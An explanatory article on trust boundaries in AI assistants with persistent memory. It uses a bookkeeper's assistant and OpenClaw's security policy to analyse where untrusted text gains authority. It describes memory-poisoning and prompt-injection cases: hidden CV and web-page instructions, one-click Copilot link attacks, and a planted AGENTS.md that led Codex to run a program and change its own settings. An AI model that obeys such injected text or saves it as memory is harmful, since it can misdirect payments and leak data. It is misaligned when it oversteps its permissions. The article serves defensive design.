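# Trust boundaries in AI systems that combine user prompts, stored memory and external memory adapters

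## The parts of an AI system with memory

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds its response one token at a time. The text available to the model while it produces a response is its context window. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and ordinary use does not change them. A model by itself therefore carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. If a user mentions on Monday that a supplier has changed its opening hours, the model has no record of the remark in a new conversation on Tuesday.

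Developers supply the missing memory with software outside the model, which saves text during or after a session and puts some of it back into the context window later. Long-term memory is text or records that remain available in later sessions, and the memory store is the file, database or service that holds them. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), an early design of this kind, compares the context window to a computer's main memory and the store to its disk. Text in the store has no effect until a function call copies it into the context window. In a test with questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations and 92.5% when it had a searchable record of them.

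Consumer assistants have since adopted the idea. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In April 2024 ChatGPT began saving short notes during chats, mostly on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that composes memories from past chats without being asked, and the 2026 version builds on that process. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, also lists files and the content of connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of memories.

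One example is an office assistant for a small firm's bookkeeper. It reads the bookkeeper's email, handles invoices and keeps notes on the bookkeeper's preferences. In a case study in *AI Memory, Mapped*, Isak, a Microsoft specialist, describes a similar email assistant whose developers encourage it to search and update its memory before it handles mail. The bookkeeper's assistant initially keeps its memory in a folder of text files on the firm's own computer. The bookkeeper can add a hosted embedding service, run by an outside company, that makes the notes searchable by meaning, and a memory server that a colleague's assistant also reads from and writes to. A memory adapter is the code that connects the assistant to a particular store or embedding service.

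### One cycle, from request to write

Suppose the user asks the assistant to deal with this morning's invoice from a printing company. The request goes first to the application, the ordinary software that surrounds the model.

The next step is retrieval, which some applications do automatically. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, HERMES, which copies its saved memory into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) when a session starts. Other applications wait for the model to request what it needs, as described in the documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool*. Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to the system prompt to view the memory folder before doing anything else. The model outputs a structured request to list the folder, and the application carries it out and returns the list as text.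 The model then requests a file, and the application returns its contents. The model never accesses the disk directly, and the developer's code determines whether the memory is stored in a folder, a database or a cloud service.

The two methods can also work together. According to *Memory Overview*, a page in the documentation for the personal agent OpenClaw, the agent loads its long-term memory file and the notes from today and yesterday at the start of every direct-message session, and uses a search tool to find the rest. Dash and colleagues, however, write that OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls the search tool. The two sources may describe different versions or settings.

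The application then assembles the context window. For the office assistant, it joins the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the retrieved notes, the conversation so far and the new message. MemGPT concatenates all the parts of its context into a single string before each call to the model.

The model can now use tools, which are functions that the application runs on request. It requests the invoice email and then the supplier's record, and the application fetches each one and appends its text to the window. Then the model requests a draft payment. After each result, the model runs again on the longer window, so the application assembles the window several times within one task. By the end, the window holds text from the developer, the user, the printing company and the assistant's own earlier sessions.

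In its response, the assistant tells the user that the payment is ready for approval. The last step is writing to memory. The model may request a change to a memory file, or the application may run a separate summarising step. Here the assistant saves a note that the printing company bills monthly and that the user likes to pay on Fridays. Next month, retrieval can find that note and add it to the model's context before any work begins.

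Real systems often skip steps. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account in which both retrieval and writing are optional at any given moment. One agent may retrieve only once, at the start of a task, while another writes continuously.

### The store, the write function and the retrieval function

Dash and colleagues reduce all this to three parts:

M = (S, W, R)

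S is the persistent store. The write function, W: C → S, takes a context from the set of possible contexts C and produces an update to the store. The retrieval function, R: Q → P(E), takes a query from the set Q and returns some of the stored entries E, where P(E) is the set of all subsets of E. For the office assistant, S is the folder, W produced the line about Fridays, and R will return that line next month.

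The notation is a little loose, since the effect of a write depends on what the store already holds. Hu and colleagues make this explicit and split writing into two operations:

new memory = evolve(form(old memory, session material))

Formation turns tool outputs, reasoning and other material from the session into candidate entries. Evolution fits the candidates into the existing memory and may merge duplicates, settle conflicts or discard what seems useless. ChatGPT's background process does this when it changes a note about an upcoming trip into a note about a past one, so an entry can end up with wording that nobody typed.

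The compact definition shows where trouble can start. W takes the whole context as input, including the printing company's email. R returns entries, which have no provenance (a record of where an entry came from and what it derives from) unless the developer builds it in.

Dash and colleagues sort the entries into three types:

- Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world. The user pays invoices on Fridays.
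- Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out. In March the bank rejected a transfer that lacked a reference number, and a second attempt with the number went through.
- Procedural memory holds reusable instructions for a kind of task. Match the invoice to an order, check the amount, draft the payment, ask for approval.

The terms for types of memory vary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) borrows from psychology, using "semantic" memory for general knowledge, "episodic" memory for records of particular events, and "working" memory for the context window. The term "procedural memory" is used more consistently, though *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) includes more than a list of steps, such as what must be true before a step begins and what marks the task as finished.

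Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target for an attacker because it directly governs what the agent does. That seems generally right, but a single false fact can do the same damage. A false note that the printing company has a new bank account would redirect a payment without changing any step of the procedure.

### Forms of storage

The simplest memory store is a text file. OpenClaw keeps durable facts in one file and running notes in a separate file for each day, and according to its documentation, "there is no hidden state". Anyone who can open the folder can read what the agent has saved.

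Consumer products more often keep extracted facts, which are short statements that a model draws from longer conversations. Claude saves them as individual topics during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and users can read, edit or delete each topic. Extracted facts are separate from their source, so in both Claude and ChatGPT, a memory may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

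A vector database stores each entry with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the entry's meaning. For example, *memory-system*, a memory server that individuals and teams can run for their own agents, splits documents into sections, embeds each section and stores the results in a PostgreSQL database. A knowledge graph stores things and the relations between them, such as "the printing company supplies the firm" and "the user approves payments", so that a search can follow links from one item to the next. Hu and colleagues place the memory frameworks Zep and A-MEM in this group.

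Retrieval from a body of documents is also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from agent memory because RAG traditionally draws on documents that someone else maintains, while memory comes from the agent's own activity. They concede that the line has blurred. The office assistant would blur it further, since much of its activity is reading documents that other people sent.

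A system can combine these forms. OpenClaw, for example, builds a search index on top of its text files. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) points out that the forms differ in how easily people can inspect and correct them. A bookkeeper can spot a wrong line in a text file but can't read a column of embeddings.

### Embeddings and nearest-neighbour search

A separate model, the embedding model, turns each text into its list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. In this invented example, the assistant's store holds three notes, and the query "When is the printer's bill due?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

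| Stored note | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the printing company within 30 days | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| The bank rejects transfers without a reference number | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| The user prefers meetings in the morning | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, multiplies two lists position by position, adds the products, and divides by the product of their lengths. Every list here has length 1 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1), so the division changes nothing. The first note scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the second 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.0 = 0.80, and the third 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Nearest-neighbour search returns the k entries with the highest scores. With k = 2, only the notes about payment terms and the bank go into the context window.

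OpenClaw's *Memory search* documentation describes cutting notes into small chunks and searching them by embeddings, keywords or both. Embedding search is meant to find relevant notes even when they share almost no words with the query. In OpenClaw's example, a search for "gateway host" finds a note about "the machine running OpenClaw". Keywords work better for exact strings such as an invoice number, so the agent can run both searches in parallel and merge the results.

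The score does not depend on who wrote a note or whether it is true. A false note about payment terms would also score 0.96 if it had the same embedding.

Where this work happens depends on which components the office assistant uses. In its basic form, the assistant matches keywords on the firm's computer. With the hosted embedding service switched on, the text of each note and query goes to an outside company, which sends back the numbers. With the shared memory server, S is on another machine, and two assistants call W and R on it.

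### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a model follows text in the material it reads as an instruction, against the intent of the user or operator. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and if the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

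This is possible because the model receives the contents of its context window as one sequence of tokens. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p ‖ d), where p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, ‖ means joining end to end, and F is the model. The outside data may contain instructions of its own.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a form field and poorly written software pastes it into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the user's input separately, so that the database can never read it as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups SQL injection and prompt injection together but notes that the same fix does not work for prompt injection,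 because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates code from data. David C agrees about the mechanism but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect an equally complete fix.

Developers use special markers to label each part of the context window as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. These roles are supposed to carry different levels of authority over what the system does. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models distinguish these roles by their labels. They trained a classifier to identify a text's role from a model's internal activity, using the same web text under every label so that only the label differed. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. The classifier gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning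 when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the labels attributed the whole conversation to the user. The role it detected here depended on the writing style and hardly at all on the labels.

That conversation was a case study on one small model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Crude attacks mostly failed. A fake user command hidden in a web page worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time on every other model. Forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to 56–70%. The models date from 2025. Newer ones may well score differently, but they also receive their input as one sequence.

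*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no method can prevent every prompt injection when instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. The theorem does not rule out defences that make attacks rarer or limit the damage.

The office assistant's context window holds the printing company's email, the saved line about Fridays and the user's request in a single sequence. If a sentence in the email reads like an instruction, the assistant may act on it at once. It may also write the sender's words to S, and R can retrieve them weeks later in a session where nobody has opened the email. This is memory poisoning, and tracing it requires finding each trust boundary, a point where text passes from a party with less authority to a component that may give the text more.

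## What a trust boundary is

The term is older than language models. It comes from threat modelling, in which engineers search a software design for ways an attacker could misuse the system.

### Origins in software threat modelling

A threat model often starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows outside parties, the processes that handle data, the stores that hold it, and arrows for its movement between them. In the early 2000s, Microsoft's engineers built a threat-modelling method on these diagrams. They drew a dashed line, the trust boundary, wherever an arrow joined two parts that deserved different degrees of trust. They used the diagram with a checklist called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Elevation of privilege, which means gaining powers one should not have, comes closest to what happens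 in memory poisoning.

For the office assistant, with ┆ for each dashed line, the path of an invoice looks like this:

printing company ┆ assistant ┆ notes folder → assistant, next month ┆ payment system

There is a trust boundary between the assistant and its notes folder because some of the text in the folder originally came from the printing company. A designer could easily leave this boundary out and treat the two as parts of one trusted system, since the folder is on the firm's own computer and only the assistant and the bookkeeper write to it.

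A draft threat model by OpenClaw (2026) has this omission. It has five trust boundaries: access through messaging channels, isolation between sessions, tool execution, external content, and the supply of downloadable skills. Its six data flows connect the channels, the gateway (the program that routes messages to the agent), the agent, its tools, outside websites and the skill marketplace. No flow goes into or out of memory, and the threat list has no entry for a poisoned memory file. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model*, an outside analysis of the same software, includes poisoning of the vector memory store and rates the threat high.

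MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains public catalogues of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and trusted data on the other. Validation code moves data safely from the untrusted side to the trusted side. Under *CWE-501*, MITRE's entry for trust boundary violations, a program has this weakness if it mixes trusted and untrusted data in one data structure or message. The entry goes back to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a 2005 taxonomy of coding errors by Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw.

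MITRE's example is a web application that takes a username from an incoming request and puts it in the session object before checking that the user has logged in. Other parts of a program commonly look in the session object for facts about the current user. Storing the name does no damage until another programmer finds it there and reasonably assumes that somebody has checked it. Long-term memory can create the same problem. If the assistant saves a sentence from an email among the bookkeeper's own preferences without recording where it came from, it cannot tell them apart in a later session.

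The weakness class already applies to AI agents. GCVE's database page for the class, *Trust Boundary Violation*, lists 57 vulnerabilities. The newest, from April 2026, is in the agent OpenClaw. Software with the right credentials could send OpenClaw a wake-up message, and OpenClaw would put its contents in the trusted system channel of the prompt when it should have handled them as an untrusted event.

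Read literally, MITRE's definition covers every context window that contains somebody else's text. This is accurate but doesn't help a designer much, because every assistant that reads email has the weakness in the same place. The definition also divides data into only two classes, trusted and untrusted, which is too coarse for many tasks. For example, an assistant should be able to use a supplier's email to find the amount of an invoice without letting that email change where the payment goes.

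### A three-question test

The definition given earlier is more useful because it turns on authority: data passes from a party with less of it to a component that may grant more. Three questions locate such a point:

1. Who could have written this text?
2. What will its reader let it do?
3. What check stands between them?

The first question is who *could* have written the text, because the assistant usually can't verify who did. This includes anyone who could have changed the text on its way. The reader in the second question is whatever component uses the text, whether a model or ordinary code. The check in the third question is anything that can refuse the text or limit what the reader would otherwise let it do.

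The first two questions can be written as a condition. For a text x and a reader r, a trust boundary lies between them if, for at least one party p among the possible writers of x,

grants(r, x) ⊄ may(p)

Here grants(r, x) is the set of things the reader lets the text cause, may(p) is the set of things that party has the right to cause, and ⊄ means "is not contained in". For example, a stranger who emails the firm is allowed to supply information. If the assistant also lets the email trigger a draft payment or a change to a saved note, those two actions exceed what the stranger is allowed to do, and a check has to stop them.

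| Text | Who could have written it | What its reader lets it do | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment order in the bank's own website | The bookkeeper, or anyone with the bookkeeper's login | Move money | Password and a second approval |
| The printing company's email | Anyone who can send mail to the firm | Influence the assistant's next tool request | None, if the application passes the text straight to the model |
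| Last month's note about the printing company | The bookkeeper, the assistant and, through the assistant, the printing company | Influence every session that retrieves it | None, if the application saves whatever the model asks it to save |

Whether text crosses a trust boundary depends on what the program reading it can do with it. The contents of an email can't affect a program that only counts incoming emails, but they could lead an assistant with a payment tool to send money. A developer can therefore create a trust boundary by adding a tool, even if no new text enters the system.

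### Four neighbouring terms

An attack surface is all the places where an attacker can try to get data into or out of a system. In an investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) observed that the attack surface grows as users connect more data sources, services and skills. A trust boundary is a single crossing, and it may be far from any entry point. For example, nobody outside the firm can connect to the notes folder, but text can gain authority there.

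An access-control rule specifies which account may do what to which object. Suppose the firm's computer lets only the bookkeeper and the assistant write to the notes folder. When the assistant copies a fraudster's bank details into a note, the operating system permits the write because the assistant's account is allowed to make it. The rule has worked as designed, but the folder now contains text from the fraudster. Such a rule can guard a trust boundary only where the account it checks is also the source of the content.

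A network perimeter separates machines inside an organisation from machines outside it. On an ordinary installation, according to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. This keeps strangers from connecting to the agent directly, but it does not block the web pages and emails the agent fetches, because they arrive through a connection the agent opened.

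A tenant boundary separates each customer's or user's data from everyone else's on a shared service. It is one kind of trust boundary, but a system with a single tenant still has others. Even if the bookkeeper were the assistant's only user, the printing company's email would still cross a trust boundary when it entered the bookkeeper's stored memory.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* uses "trust boundary" in a similar sense. It allows one boundary per gateway, around either a single operator (the person who runs the agent) or a team whose members trust each other. Session keys only route messages to the right conversation and do not authorise anyone. Anyone hosting several customers should run a separate gateway for each.

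### Why an instruction to the model is not a boundary

Many developers tell the model to treat outside text as data and ignore any commands in it. They put this instruction in the system prompt or beside the text, and some also wrap the text in tags. OpenClaw's 2026 threat model counts the combination of tags and a security notice as one of its five trust boundaries. It still rates the remaining risk from commands in fetched content as high, because the model may not follow the wrapper's instructions. It also notes that new ways to escape the tags appear regularly.

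Strictly, a trust boundary needs a check that can block a request. A login page rejects a wrong password, however persuasive the visitor is. The instruction to ignore commands is more text in the context window, and only the model can apply it, which is the component the attacker is trying to influence. The instruction makes the model less likely to request a fraudulent payment, but it doesn't affect whether the application would carry out such a request.

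You can tell the two apart by considering what would happen if the model ignored the instruction completely. There is a check only if the bookkeeper would still have to approve the payment on a separate screen before the money could leave the account.

Every check fails sometimes, since permission code has bugs and tired people approve things they should refuse. But a developer can find and fix a bug in permission code. A model's resistance varies with the wording of the attack, so an attacker can keep rewording it, and the inseparability theorem described earlier rules out a complete fix while instructions and data share one unseparated representation. The instruction is still worth keeping because it makes attacks rarer. OpenClaw now treats it in roughly this way. In the project's trust model, prompt guardrails "reduce model abuse risk", while authentication, tool policy and isolation provide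 the firmer limits.

### A hard case: OpenClaw's memory files

OpenClaw stores long-term memory in a file called MEMORY.md and daily notes in a folder called memory, both in the agent's workspace on the operator's machine. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* classifies these files as trusted local operator state. The maintainers reject reports of vulnerabilities that require write access to them, such as an attacker writing malicious content into a memory file that memory search then returns.

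The argument has four premises:

1. The memory files are ordinary files in the operator's workspace.
2. The machine is inside a trusted administrative boundary, so anyone who can edit those files is already a trusted operator.
3. A vulnerability must give somebody authority that they did not already have.
4. Memory search exists to return what the files contain.

A report that begins with edited memory files and ends with a search result therefore does not describe a vulnerability. The maintainers imply the third premise when they require each report to show an effect on a documented boundary.

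The argument is sound for one kind of attacker, someone who has broken into the operator's account and can edit the notes. That attacker can usually also change the agent's settings or run programs, so planting a false memory would be a roundabout use of the access.

The wording of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* has changed, mostly on prompt injection. An early version had no clause on memory and put all prompt injection attacks out of scope. OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify workspace memory trust boundary* then added the memory clause and kept the blanket exclusion. A later version of the *Security Policy* narrowed the exclusion to attacks that show only prompt injection and don't bypass policy, authentication or the sandbox (an isolated environment for running commands).

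OpenClaw expanded the group inside the trust boundary but left the memory clause unchanged. In May 2026 it described one trusted operator per gateway, and by September it had extended this to a team whose members trust each other. *Memory architecture*, OpenClaw's documentation for the memory system, still placed the memory files inside the operator's boundary in late October, on the grounds that any process able to edit them already controls the workspace.

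#### The objection

The second premise leaves out the agent, which also writes to the daily notes as it works and may have just read a web page or a stranger's message. A stranger can therefore add to the notes without access to the operator's machine, by writing a sentence that the agent decides to save. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives the example of malicious instructions in a forwarded message, which can stay in persistent memory and still be available to the agent a week later.

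MITRE reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw stored scraped web pages, user commands and the output of third-party skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry. It also found that a single agent both took in untrusted input and carried out high-privilege actions.

The policy's own assumptions strengthen the objection. The maintainers do not regard the model as a trusted principal, meaning a party whose requests carry authority in their own right, and they advise operators to assume that injected content can manipulate the model. But the model can cause edits to the memory files. Under the second premise, everyone who can edit those files is a trusted operator, so the model would be one too. There is no contradiction if the premise covers only people and programs with their own access to the machine, but then it does not apply to text that reaches the files through the model.

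OpenClaw's maintainers do set a boundary between model and operator elsewhere. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a flaw in the tool the agent uses to change its gateway's settings. The tool relied on a hand-written list of forbidden settings, which omitted sensitive settings the software had since acquired. A model under an attacker's influence could change how the gateway executed commands, forwarded credentials or indexed memory, and the changes could survive a restart. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity because this guard was their explicit boundary between model and operator. They replaced the forbidden list with a short list of permitted changes.

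So a manipulated model crosses a boundary when it writes to the settings but not when it writes to the memory files, although both writes persist. A changed setting can remove a control outright, while a false memory can only influence a model that the remaining controls still restrain. That difference justifies a lower severity rating for memory writes, but it doesn't show that the operator wrote what is in the memory files.

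#### The reply and its limits

The best reply also starts from distrust of the model. If injected text can always manipulate the model, a report that shows only a successful injection demonstrates what the maintainers already assume. On this view, a poisoned memory is one more way to manipulate an untrusted model. The maintainers put their security boundaries in controls around the model, such as authentication, tool policy, sandboxing and command approval, and they accept reports of injection that gets past one of those controls. Flaws in memory features can also qualify. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) includes a July advisory about a memory tool that let a caller read any local file, not just the intended sources.

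This is a reasonable rule for sorting bug reports, and it matches the strict sense of a boundary as something that can block an action. How much it protects an operator depends on whether the other controls are on. By default, OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off and lets a single trusted operator's agent run commands on the host machine without approval. If a poisoned note then leads the agent to run a harmful command, there was no sandbox or approval step to bypass, so the maintainers would probably close the report despite the harm to the operator.

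The policy also advises people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways under separate operating-system accounts or, better, on separate machines. That protects users from one another, and a dedicated account with few files limits what a manipulated agent can reach. Messages from outside can still manipulate the agent, however, because a bookkeeper with their own machine and gateway still receives the printing company's email.

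A stronger answer is in the memory system itself, where the maintainers have put a check at the point MITRE criticised. OpenClaw now calls the write path "the security boundary", on the same page that places the files inside the operator's boundary. The two statements are compatible because the operator's boundary concerns who may touch the files, while the write path concerns whose words may enter long-term memory. The three-question test is about the latter, and it puts a trust boundary between what the agent reads and the notes it saves, whatever the file permissions are.

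The check uses origin labels. OpenClaw marks each indexed entry as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system, and stores the label outside the text so that a note's contents cannot set its own label. A background process promotes useful daily notes to MEMORY.md. Ordinary code removes untrusted and system entries before the model receives the candidates for promotion.

The labels were less reliable in July 2026. That month's version of OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* acknowledged that the software did not track where content came from within a single turn. If the owner asked for a summary of a web page, the summary was given the same level of trust as the owner. But the document ended with an example in which such a summary was labeled untrusted. By late October the maintainers had fixed much of this problem. Once a tool reports that its result came from the network,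 everything the assistant writes until the user's next message counts as untrusted.

Two gaps remain. The rule depends on tools marking their results as coming from the network, which tools that read local files do not do. If an OpenClaw user saves an emailed invoice to disk and later asks the agent to read it, a resulting note could carry the agent's own label and qualify for promotion. According to OpenClaw's *Provenance* page, the exclusions also do not stop a tool with file access from writing to the memory files directly.

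## Where untrusted input enters

Text can enter a system by several routes that hide who wrote it, such as through a saved invoice. To find the system's trust boundaries, a designer has to list every route by which text arrives and trace each one back to the people who could have written the text.

### A procedure in four steps

1. List every source of text that can reach the context window or the memory store.
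2. Name everyone who can write to each source.
3. Trace the text to its last use, including uses in later sessions.
4. Mark each point where the text gains authority and no check can refuse it.

A good way to start listing the sources of input is to print the complete context window from one ordinary task and identify where each part came from. This turns up sources that are easy to forget, such as tool descriptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a malicious tool server that hides instructions in those descriptions. No single task uses every source, so the designer also has to check the connected services and all the code that can write to the memory store.

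The biased content in a saved memory and the instruction to save it can come from different sources. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of attacks through social media posts, distinguishes between these two paths. For example, a company's web page might call the company reliable, while a link elsewhere supplies the instruction to remember that claim. Someone who inspected only the page would see ordinary advertising.

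The threat model of Apache Magpie (2026) is a useful pattern for the second step. Magpie is a framework of instructions and tools that open-source maintainers use to run AI agents on their own computers. Magpie's own maintainers list twelve classes of input and state who controls each one, how far to trust it and which component reads it. They treat issue reports and comments as untrusted even on a private tracker, because any account with access can write there.

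The third step follows the invoice email from the earlier diagram all the way to the bank:

email → context window → note → next month's context window → draft payment → approval → bank

A designer who stopped at the first context window would see only a summary of an email. The fourth step applies the three-question test at each arrow. Here the bookkeeper can refuse the payment, but there is no check that could reject the note. The approval also offers less protection than it appears to if the bookkeeper compares the account number on the screen with the assistant's own notes, because both contain the false number.

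Some apparent checks fail at this step. Apache Magpie's settings may add to its safety rules but may not weaken them, and the project documents that the model applies this restriction and no code does. By the strict standard set out earlier, the restriction is an instruction rather than a check, so the designer should mark the point as unchecked.

### The office assistant's entry points

| Source of text | Who could have written it | Last use | Where authority rises without a check |
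|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | The bookkeeper, or anyone with the bookkeeper's login | Any later session, if saved | Nowhere, for the bookkeeper's own words |
| Pasted text | Whoever wrote the original | Any later session, if saved | The application labels it as the user's message |
| Prompt filled in by a link | Whoever made the link | Any later session, if saved | The application labels it as the user's message |
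| Email, attachment or calendar invitation | Anyone who can send mail to the firm | A draft payment, this month or later | It can influence tool requests and notes |
| Supplier record, fetched by a tool | Staff, and the supplier if staff copy details from its emails | A draft payment | The assistant takes it for the firm's own information |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier of each tool | Every session | They can steer the model before it calls any tool |
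| Instruction file in a folder | Whoever supplied the folder or put the file there | Every task in the folder, or longer if it changes settings | The assistant loads it as instructions |
| Software package | Its developers, or anyone who takes over their account | Until somebody undoes its changes | Its code runs with the bookkeeper's permissions |
| The assistant's earlier output | The assistant and everyone whose text it had read | Any later session, if saved | A summary may omit who supplied the facts |
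| Notes folder | The bookkeeper, the assistant and everyone whose text it has read | Every session that retrieves the note | The assistant takes the note for its own record |
| Shared memory server | All of these people, plus the colleague and everyone who writes to the colleague's assistant | Later sessions of both assistants | One assistant relies on what the other saved |

The table omits the hosted embedding service because the service returns numbers rather than text, but those numbers determine which notes the assistant retrieves.

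### Text that arrives as the user's message

Suppose a bookkeeper's chat box receives a request to remember that a printing company has new bank details. The bookkeeper may have typed the request after phoning the company, pasted it with the rest of a letter, or clicked a link that someone else had set up to enter it. The application labels it as the user's message in all three cases.

In all of these cases the text arrived through the user's channel, but that does not establish who wrote it. The author matters because the right to change a supplier's bank details belongs to a person. In the notation used earlier, grants(r, x) is the same however the request arrived, while may(p) depends on whether p is the bookkeeper, the letter's author or the person who made the link.

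If the bookkeeper has read a short text before sending it, we can reasonably say that the bookkeeper adopts its words, much as a manager adopts a letter by signing it. This is much less plausible for a ten-page contract pasted in with a request for a summary, since the bookkeeper may want the summary to avoid reading the contract. It is not true at all if a link submits a prompt that the bookkeeper never saw.

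*SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for secure agent memory, uses a model to judge whether each sentence in the user's message asks the assistant to remember something. If a sentence does, the model also judges whether the information to be remembered appears in the user's own words or only in a document the user points to. For example, a request to save the dark mode suggestion the user liked counts as the user's own words, but a request to remember the settings in an attached file does not.

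This classifier reads only the user's own words, so another part of the software must first separate them from pasted material. Prompts pre-filled by a link are even harder to handle. If one asks the assistant to remember a company as trustworthy, the request is complete in itself and refers to no document, so the classifier would probably attribute it to the user. The application could avoid this mistake because it can detect and record when a prompt came from a web address.

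Products differ in what they do when a user clicks a link that contains a prompt. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal that needed only one click on a genuine Microsoft link. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, the attacker put instructions in the part of the address that fills in a prompt, and Copilot ran them as soon as the page loaded. If a link only fills the prompt box, the user can read the prompt before sending it.

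Varonis later found a similar weakness in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, one click could expose emails, security codes and files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Both attacks were designed to steal data, but the same kind of link can also carry a request to save something.

### Email and tool results

Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an email may influence the assistant without any input from the user. A calendar invitation may do the same. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a report on criminal forums, describes a tool that hides instructions in an invitation's agenda. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an agent that summarises the day's meetings may then read it.

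The name in an email's "From" line may be false, and Apache Magpie's maintainers do not accept it as authorisation for anything. Even verifying the sender shows only which mailbox the message came from, and someone may have broken into that mailbox.

Untrusted input can also enter through tool results, though this is less obvious. For example, an encrypted connection can verify that a response came from the code-hosting site GitHub, but any GitHub user may have written the comment inside it. Magpie's maintainers therefore accept such a response as authentic but treat its content as untrusted.

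A tool can also remove signs that content is suspicious before the model receives it. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration in which the security company Forcepoint attacked a travel assistant. The assistant's browser tool downloaded a page with hidden text, and a separate program extracted all the words, both visible and hidden. The model received plain text with no sign that part of it was hidden from human visitors. It stored a fake travel provider as a useful fact and later recommended it.

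The format in which a model receives a web page can affect how often it follows injected instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed web pages containing real injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models on plain text but was 0.2–1.1% when the page kept its structure.

An attacker's planted text can look harmless. In an experiment described in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user asks for a two-line summary of a local news item about a community garden. The item contains a note asking AI assistants to remember that this user prefers very short answers without warnings. After the session, a separate prompt asks the model to write down lasting facts about the user, including preferences. The note is not evidence of what the user prefers, but if the model saves it as a preference, a later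 answer could omit a warning the user needs.

### Repository files and install scripts

Coding agents look for instruction files in the folders where they work. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reported on one such file, AGENTS.md, which the firm Forever Security had found on a customer's computer. The file was disguised as dull engineering guidelines and aimed at OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Nobody knew how it got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

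Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. The trust covers everything in the folder, including a file from a stranger's website. In Forever's tests, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the malware, Codex ran the planted program in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings, which made every later Codex session on that computer run the attacker's command. Forever also tested a file for Anthropic's Claude Code that tried to redirect the agent's traffic to the researchers' server, and it worked about half the time.

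Apache Magpie's maintainers draw a better boundary by treating a repository that the operator has opened but not formally adopted as untrusted, whatever its files are called. Under their rule, opening the repository must never be enough to install an attacker's code.

An install script runs when somebody installs a software package. It has that person's permissions, so it can usually edit any file they can, including memory files, without having to persuade a model. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) reports that Cisco's researchers compromised Claude Code's memory by a route that began with a package install, and that the flaw has since been fixed. OpenClaw's maintainers would regard this attacker as already in control of the workspace, but the package is still an entry point because uninstalling it does not remove what its script wrote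 elsewhere.

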